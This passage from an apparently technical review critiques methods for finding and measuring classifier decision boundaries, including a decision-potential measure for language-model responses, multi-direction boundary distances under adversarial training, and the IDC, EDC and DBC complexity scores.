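It is also unclear how many queries the attack needs. Kazoom and colleagues allowed ten iterations per row. The average was between 3.27 and 7.56 on the three easier datasets. It was exactly 10 for seven of the eight models on the other two, so every run on those seven used the full allowance. These averages exclude the many queries needed to estimate SHAP values. Programs also usually compute SHAP values from a model's scores, while the attack is meant for someone who sees only labels.

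### Ties between a language model's responses

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Liang and colleagues treat each possible response as a class, with a probability equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities. A prompt is on the decision boundary when two responses tie for the highest probability. The number of classes is enormous. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and handles up to 32,768 tokens at a time, which allows roughly 10^170,000 sequences.

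To measure how close a prompt x is to a tie, Liang and colleagues define its decision potential as

Φ(x) = (log P(y₁|x) − log P(y₂|x))²,

where y₁ and y₂ are the two most probable responses. They call the values of Φ over all prompts the Decision Potential Surface. If the top two responses have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the difference in natural logarithms is 1.39 and the potential is 1.92. The potential is zero exactly when the top two responses tie, so the decision boundary is the surface's contour at height zero.

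The same definition works for a single token. The classes are the tokens that could come next, and the boundary consists of texts after which two tokens tie for the highest probability. The model computes all these probabilities in one pass, so finding the top two is easy. Finding the top two whole responses is harder because no program can check every candidate.

Liang and colleagues therefore sample K responses from the model and use the two most probable in the sample. Suppose the three most probable responses have probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05. With 20 samples, there is a 12 per cent chance that the second response never appears. If the first and third do appear, the estimate is then 4.32 instead of 1.92.

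### Error bounds for the sampled potential

The main theorem says that the error in the estimated potential is at most

2R² √(log(4/δ) / (2K)),

where R is the difference in log-probability between the most and least probable responses in the sample. The bound is supposed to hold with probability at least 1 − δ − 2(1 − p)^K, where p is the probability of the sample's most probable response.

The proof wrongly assumes that the second most probable response is no more likely to be missing from the sample than the most probable one. It also misapplies Hoeffding's inequality, which concerns averages, to the highest values in a sample.

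A counterexample shows that the theorem itself fails. Suppose one response has a probability of 0.5, another has 0.001, and the rest have one in a billion each. In 1,000 samples, the second response is missing 37 per cent of the time. When it is missing, the estimate is about 401, while the true potential is 39. With δ = 0.05, the theorem allows an error of more than 38 at most 5 per cent of the time, but here the error exceeds 360 in 37 per cent of cases.

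Liang and colleagues also prove a second bound, which avoids this problem. In its simplest version, the estimate is exact if the sample contains both top responses. This is at least 95 per cent likely when K is at least 3.69 divided by the probability of the less likely of the two. That is 37 samples when this probability is 0.1 and about 3,700 in the counterexample. A more general version accepts any response whose log-probability is within η of the runner-up's and allows an error of up to η(2Δ + η), where Δ is the true difference between the top two.

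Long responses need far more samples. If each token in the most probable 100-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.000027, and the rule requires at least 139,000 samples. At 0.7 per token, it requires about 10^16. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest working with single tokens in such cases.

### What the experiments measure

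Liang and colleagues tested the sampling on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with prompts from Wikipedia and several collections of training conversations. They varied K from 10 to 20,000 and used the estimate at 20,000 as the reference. The error fell to zero as K approached 20,000, but it measures only the difference from the reference, which may itself be wrong.

With 10,000 samples, they report an error below 64 with 90 per cent confidence and below 256 with 99 per cent. They argue that even 256 is not excessive, because the potential is a square. But an error of 64 is far too large to confirm a boundary point, because it could give an exactly tied prompt a potential of 64, which corresponds to one response being about 3,000 times as probable as the other.

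Liang and colleagues also compared the top two responses by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, scaled for length. The average was 0.15 for prompts with potentials below 0.1, and 0.32 for prompts with potentials below 10. By their own definition, the prompts with low potentials are the ones nearest the boundary, though they mistakenly call these the high-confidence cases. The top two responses therefore tend to be most alike near a tie, and many of these ties may be between two wordings of the same answer.

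This affects their comparison of models before and after alignment training, which teaches a model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. On a set of harmful prompts, the aligned models had flatter surfaces with broad areas of low potential, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign of a strong preference for refusal. But a low potential means only that two responses are almost equally probable. Someone has to read the responses to find out whether they are two polite refusals or a refusal and a set of harmful instructions.

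They also trained Llama-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books. Some unlearning methods made the surface jagged even for unrelated prompts, and continued training on other text reduced the damage. The potential is a more natural fit for this experiment, which looks at how confidence changes across prompts and doesn't require finding a tie.

The method scores prompts that someone supplies and doesn't generate new ones. Liang and colleagues drew the contour plots by placing the prompts in a plane and interpolating between their scores, so the continuous lines at height zero can pass through places where there is no prompt. As with table rows, there may be no prompt with an exact tie.

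Generating a boundary prompt would require a search over text, such as turning one prompt into another that gets a different response, one token at a time. The search would produce two neighbouring prompts with different responses. Trying every single-token replacement in a 20-token prompt, with a vocabulary of 100,000, would require scoring about two million prompts. At 2,500 samples per prompt, the number used in the alignment experiment, that is about five billion responses.

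## What boundary points have shown about trained networks

Researchers have used boundary points to measure how far the boundary lies from real images, how it bends, and how training changes both. Paiton and colleagues searched in up to 50 directions around each image instead of finding only the nearest boundary point.

### Distance in many directions

One experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, and two ResNet-50 networks, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained adversarially. For each image, a solver searched for the smallest change that altered the prediction. It then repeated the search, requiring each new change to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, for up to 50 changes.

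The table restates the reported accuracies as the number of images, out of 100, that lie farther than a given distance from the boundary. One unit of distance is again a change in one pixel value from 0 to 1.

| Further than | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarial, 1st | Adversarial, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
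| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

Adversarial training moves the boundary several times further from the inputs. The distance grows slowly from one direction to the next. In the ordinary network, the median distance is above 0.1 for the first direction and still below 0.25 for the tenth. The changes needed to reach the boundary become visible at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the 50th for the ordinary one.

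So many close directions are hard to reconcile with a single flat boundary. Along a line at an angle θ to the perpendicular, the distance to a flat boundary is the shortest distance divided by cos θ, and the squared cosines for any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. So if ten mutually perpendicular directions all reach a flat boundary within 0.25 units, the shortest distance to it is at most 0.25/√10, or about 0.079. Yet for at least 43 images in the ordinary network, the nearest point found is more than 0.1 away and the tenth is within 0.25 (assuming that the distances increase from one direction to the next, as the search is designed to ensure). Either the boundary around these images bends or has several pieces, or the solver missed a point at least a fifth closer than the nearest one it found.

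The boundary has several pieces, because different directions lead to different classes. Paiton and colleagues measured the variety of these classes by its entropy, which is higher when more classes appear and when they appear equally often. Averaged over the ten source classes, the entropy was 1.52 for the ordinary ResNet and 1.70 for the adversarially trained one. If these values use natural logarithms, they correspond to 4.6 and 5.5 equally common neighbouring classes. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial training brings a wider range of classes close to each image, but the evidence is thin. In a second, larger architecture the averages were 1.59 and 1.66, and for cats the entropy rose with adversarial training in one architecture and fell in the other.

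The evidence that adversarial training increases the distance to the boundary is much stronger. The increase appeared in both architectures, and distances differed far less between architectures than between the two kinds of training. It also appeared on MNIST, where the boundary was more than 2 units away for about 350 of 500 images after adversarial training, compared with 9 after ordinary training.

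To test between the 50 directions, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions from the subspace spanned by the 50, which is the set of all their combinations, and bisected along each. The distances to the boundary again increased smoothly as the researchers added dimensions, with most of the increase in the first few. They argue that this contradicts the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or come from sharp spikes in the boundary.

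That seems right for the subspaces they searched, but each subspace covers at most 50 of 3,072 dimensions, and the solver chose those 50 because the boundary was close, so the results are weak evidence about the rest. A hundred random directions are enough to estimate an average distance. For one image, ten repetitions gave an average of 0.0933 with a standard deviation of 0.0007. But a hundred directions could easily miss a narrow gap where the boundary recedes.

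They also left out boundary points with pixel values below 0 or above 1, which removed up to 60 per cent of the directions for the ordinary network. On MNIST, about 90 per cent went out of range in subspaces of only six dimensions, probably because the background is black. If a direction brightens a background pixel, its opposite would push that pixel below 0, and a random mixture contains both kinds. The remaining directions are not an even sample of the subspace.

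### The search decides which part of the boundary one sees

A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions. A cylinder of radius 2 has a curvature of 1/2 around its circumference and 0 along its length. These two values are its principal curvatures. A decision boundary in the space of CIFAR-10 images has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, and their average is the mean curvature.

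Paiton and colleagues computed boundary curvatures for 50 images, using networks with a smooth activation function so that the necessary second derivatives exist. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter. Mean curvature was also lower at boundary points between two test images than at those between a test image and its adversarial example.

A search can produce such a difference on its own. For example, suppose a boundary lies one unit above a row of images and has ripples 0.06 units long that rise and fall by 0.001 units, so its height at horizontal position u is 1 + 0.001 cos(100u). Lines drawn straight up from the images cross the ripples at every phase, so the curvatures they find range from −10 to 10 and average zero. A search for the nearest boundary point always ends close to the bottom of a ripple, where the curvature is about 10. Both results are correct, but either one alone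 would give a misleading idea of the boundary. Real boundaries are more complicated. At every point that Paiton and colleagues measured, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others.

Measured curvature also depends on the directions chosen at a given point. It was much larger within the subspaces found by the solver than within random ones. The mean curvature can be close to zero even when the curvature in a few directions is large. If ten of the 3,071 principal curvatures were 5 and the rest were zero, the mean would be 0.016.

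Every method in the earlier sections has a bias of this kind, from the choice of lines, from abandoning searches that reach a third class, or from the limits of a generator. Anyone who claims that "the boundary of this network is nearly flat" therefore needs to name the search that found the boundary points.

Some biases in surveying the boundary are accidental. Warren He and colleagues used the random perpendicular directions described earlier, but they clipped pixel values to the valid range before classifying each image, which made their survey less even than it appeared. Paiton and colleagues repeated this on 100 MNIST images and found that clipping left no two directions perpendicular. On a black background, clipping removes all darkening but keeps the brightening, which makes the directions more alike. For an entirely black image, two random directions that start 90 degrees apart end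 up about 71 degrees apart.

Earlier curvature measurements may also need checking. Paiton and colleagues tested two published formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1 divided by the radius. One formula was often wrong by orders of magnitude. At radius 1, the other had an average error of 0.5 in two dimensions, 0.2 in five and 0.1 in ten, which is exactly what one extra zero among otherwise correct values would give. This error is nearly harmless in thousands of dimensions, where one extra zero barely changes the average.

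### DeepDIG's measure of complexity

The first measure that Karimi and colleagues compute from DeepDIG's points, IDC (input space decision boundary complexity), uses straight lines between randomly paired boundary points. On each line they classify m evenly spaced inputs and compute

(number of neighbouring inputs with different classes) / m.

IDC is the average of the scores for all the lines. A line with four changes of class scores 0.04 if it has 100 inputs and 0.004 if it has 1,000, so IDC values are comparable only when m, the number of inputs per line, is the same.

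If the boundary is flat, a line between two of its points runs along it, and the class changes at most once, because the endpoints can lie slightly off the boundary. A winding boundary crosses the line repeatedly. But IDC misses some kinds of bending. A line between two points on a sphere passes through the inside, where the class stays the same, so a sphere scores almost as low as a plane. Shorter lines also cross fewer bends, so the bunching of points that Walker saw in his reproduction would lower IDC.

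The table gives results for one pair of classes per dataset, along with each network's size and accuracy. The EDC columns come from two other measures, which use the embedding.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy (%) | IDC | EDC1, test images | EDC1, boundary points | EDC2, boundary points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 14,070 | 98.75 | 0.037 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 39.73 |
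| MNIST, fully connected | 42,310 | 97.57 | 0.018 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 58.36 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 14,070 | 89.11 | 0.035 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 37.09 |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 42,310 | 88.24 | 0.017 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 83.34 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 21,282,122 | 82.68 | 0.035 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 52.75 |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 6,166,250 | 84.71 | 0.038 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 38.51 |

The clearest difference is between convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in an image, and fully connected networks, which treat all pixels alike. On both greyscale datasets, the convolutional network has about twice the IDC of the fully connected one. Karimi and colleagues suggest that the ability to extract complex patterns leads to a more complex boundary. This is plausible, but two comparisons aren't enough to establish it.

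The paper's explanation for CIFAR-10 is wrong. It attributes GoogLeNet's higher IDC partly to an excessive number of parameters, but ResNet has more than three times as many, and the larger network has the lower IDC on all three datasets. The difference between 0.035 and 0.038 is also small enough that training the same networks again might reverse it.

For the MNIST convolutional network, Karimi and colleagues also measured IDC for all 45 pairs of digits. Among the pairs that include 0, the pair 0 and 9 scored highest and the pair 0 and 5 lowest. They find this reasonable because 0 and 9 both contain a loop. They propose using such scores to find the pairs that a network is likely to confuse. One could test whether this works by comparing the 45 scores with the number of test images the network confuses in each pair.

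### Complexity in the embedding

For the EDC (embedding space decision boundary complexity) measures, Karimi and colleagues train a separate linear classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), to distinguish the two classes using the embeddings of their training images. EDC1 is the average distance from the SVM's flat separating surface, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. EDC2 is the SVM's accuracy. A boundary point counts as correctly classified if the SVM assigns it to the class from which DeepDIG's search started.

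Boundary points are three to nine times closer to the separating surface than test images are. Karimi and colleagues take this as proof that points near the boundary in the input space are also near it in the embedding. No experiment was needed to show this, because the last layer is linear and every input with tied logits therefore lies exactly on the network's own flat boundary in the embedding. With ten classes, DeepDIG's tolerance of 0.0001 still keeps the logit difference below about 0.001. For boundary points, EDC1 mostly measures the mismatch between the network's flat boundary and the SVM's.

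EDC2 is harder to interpret, and Karimi and colleagues read it in opposite ways. They expect a more complicated boundary to give a higher value on boundary points when they define it, but they treat a lower value as a sign of a more complicated boundary when they discuss the results. They then report that EDC2 correlates strongly with IDC.

The correlation between IDC and EDC2 across the six networks is −0.86. It comes mainly from the two fully connected networks, which have the lowest IDC and the highest EDC2. Among the other four, the correlation is −0.46, which is almost uninformative with so few networks.

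A more basic problem is that EDC2 can take almost any value while the boundary stays the same. We can illustrate this with the earlier example of DeepDIG's two-way search, now treating the plane as the embedding. The boundary is a vertical line through zero, with the source class on its left. Half the boundary points come from the source side, at heights h from 0 to 1, and half come from the target side, at heights h from 3 to 4.

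| SVM's separating line | Side on which the boundary points fall | EDC2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| vertical, at 0.1 | all on the source side | 50 |
| at 0.1 × (h − 2) | low points on the target side, high points on the source side | 0 |
| at −0.1 × (h − 2) | low points on the source side, high points on the target side | 100 |

The network's boundary is the same straight line in all three rows. If the SVM's separator is offset sideways from the network's, every boundary point falls on one side of it, and EDC2 equals the share of points that came from that side. If the SVM's separator is tilted instead, EDC2 can take any value from 0 to 100. EDC2 therefore depends on how the SVM and the network's last layer are placed relative to each other, and on where the two sets of boundary points lie. It can't measure how complicated the boundary is in the embedding, since that boundary is always flat. The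 SVM's accuracy above 99 per cent on test images fits this account, because both separators handle ordinary images well and disagree only in the narrow space between the classes.

### Simpler boundaries and better predictions

In 2020, Guan and Loew proposed the decision boundary complexity (DBC) score, based on boundary points from lines between two classes, to estimate how well a network will do on new data. If boundary complexity did show this, one could choose between networks without setting aside a test set.

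The score uses principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points spreads most and the variance along each. Let p_i be the share of the total variance in direction i, and n the number of input dimensions. Then

DBC = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_n log p_n) / log n.

In a plane, points on a straight line score 0 because all their variance is in one direction, while points spread evenly around a circle score 1 because their variance is equal in both directions.

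A smooth circle and a jagged one would both score about 1, so Guan and Loew compute the score locally. They pick a random training example a from one class and b from the other, then find the k nearest neighbours of b in its own class. They locate the boundary on the lines from a to b and from a to each neighbour, and score those k + 1 points. They repeat this thousands of times for each network and average the results.

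They tested it on medical records of breast tumours, using 30 features and k = 30, and on photographs of cats and dogs, for which the results below use k = 15.

| Data | Network | Test accuracy (%) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | three layers of 20 units, with dropout | 97.0 | 0.087 |
| Tumours | one layer of 1,000 units | 92.1 | 0.113 |
| Cats and dogs | three convolutional layers, with dropout | 73.0 | 0.850 |
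| Cats and dogs | one convolutional layer | 62.6 | 0.877 |
| Cats and dogs | no convolutional layers | 58.3 | 0.887 |

A lower score goes with higher accuracy every time, and on the photographs the order stayed the same for every k that Guan and Loew tried from 3 to 30. They report p-values near zero, but these concern whether the scores of two particular networks differ, not whether the score predicts accuracy in general. Only two rankings bear on that question, one of two networks and one of three, and chance alone would get both right one time in twelve. Guan and Loew also made some networks overfit on purpose, by adding weights and removing dropout (a technique that switches off random units during training), so the score may reflect something else about those designs.

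It isn't clear that the score measures complexity in more than two dimensions. Evenly spread points on a perfectly flat boundary in 30 dimensions have the same variance in 29 directions and none in the last, which gives a score of log 29 / log 30, or 0.99. The simplest possible boundary can therefore score close to the maximum. The score also depends directly on the spread of the data. If every line from a crosses the boundary at its halfway point, the boundary points are a half-size copy of b and its neighbours, so they have the same score as those data points.

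The scores for photographs can't come from the formula as printed either. Sixteen points have at most 16 nonzero variances, so their entropy is at most log 16. Dividing by the logarithm of 67,500, the number of pixel values, gives at most 0.25, far below 0.85. Guan and Loew presumably divided by something smaller. This doesn't change the ranking if they used the same divisor for all three networks.

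Karimi and colleagues' results show the opposite pattern. On each of their three datasets, the network with the lower IDC also has the lower test accuracy. This doesn't directly contradict Guan and Loew's hypothesis, because IDC measures something different and the hypothesis covers only networks that fit the training data about equally well. Karimi and colleagues suggest that someone might prefer the fully connected networks for their simpler boundaries, but in their own experiment that choice would reduce accuracy by about one percentage point.

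Guan and Loew tested only problems with two classes. They say that a single network's score means nothing on its own and that scores can't be compared across datasets. They warn that a complicated boundary can get a low score if the sampled points miss its bends.

### A learned boundary beside the ideal one

Nobody knows where the boundary ought to be for real photographs, but it can be calculated for artificial data. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, drew examples from two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud in the plane. The best possible classifier switches class on the line halfway between the centres, because the two classes are equally likely there. Even this classifier makes errors, since the clouds overlap.

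A network with four hidden units, trained on 20,000 examples, had a boundary on average 0.0205 units from the ideal line. The network correctly classified 83.667 per cent of 30,000 new examples, compared with 83.690 per cent for the ideal classifier, a difference of seven examples. Given the reported accuracy and steepness, the centres of the clouds must be about 2 units apart and each cloud must have a standard deviation of about 1, so the error in the boundary's position is about 1 per cent of the distance between the centres.

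The near-perfect accuracy is weaker evidence of a well-placed boundary than it seems. Moving the ideal line sideways by 0.02 units would add only one or two errors in 30,000, and moving it by 0.2 units would lower the accuracy by only half a percentage point. Inputs near the boundary are almost equally likely to belong to either class, so which side they fall on has little effect on the accuracy.

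A search can locate a network's decision boundary more precisely than that boundary matches the ideal one. In this example, the true probability gap between the classes at a distance r from the ideal line is tanh(r). At a typical point on the learned boundary, the gap is about 0.02, or 200 times DeepDIG's tolerance. A search can find a point where the network's two probabilities agree to four decimal places, while the true probabilities there are 51 and 49 per cent.

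This was an easy case, with 20,000 examples for a network of 17 parameters. A large network trained on photographs is far less constrained, so its boundary can lie in odd places where there are no training examples, and there is no ideal boundary to compare it with.

Panahi and colleagues also show that a network's output need not change fastest at the boundary, contrary to a common assumption. With two classes, the ideal probabilities do change fastest there, but the logit difference that determines them grows at a constant rate everywhere, and only its change of sign marks the boundary.

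With three equally spaced classes, the probabilities don't always change fastest on the boundary. Where they change fastest depends on a, the probability of each of the two tied classes. When a is above 0.379, they change fastest on the boundary. When a is between 1/3 and 0.379, close to the point where all three classes tie, they change more slowly on the boundary than just to either side, so a search that moves towards the steepest change would move away from the boundary there. A trained network showed both patterns, with the slower change on the boundary at a = 0.35 and the fastest change on the boundary at a = 0.40.

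Steepness can also distort estimates of distance to the boundary. In another experiment, Panahi and colleagues fine-tuned a small network so that its internal sensitivity was concentrated near the boundary. The median of their linear estimate of distance, the logit divided by the length of its gradient, rose from 0.95 to 2.18, which they describe as improved robustness. But the fine-tuning penalised changes to the logits, and accuracy stayed at 96.96 per cent, so the boundary is very unlikely to have moved far enough to double the typical distance. A flatter slope at the data points would raise the estimate even if the boundary stayed in place. Finding the actual boundary points before and after fine-tuning would show whether the distances had changed.
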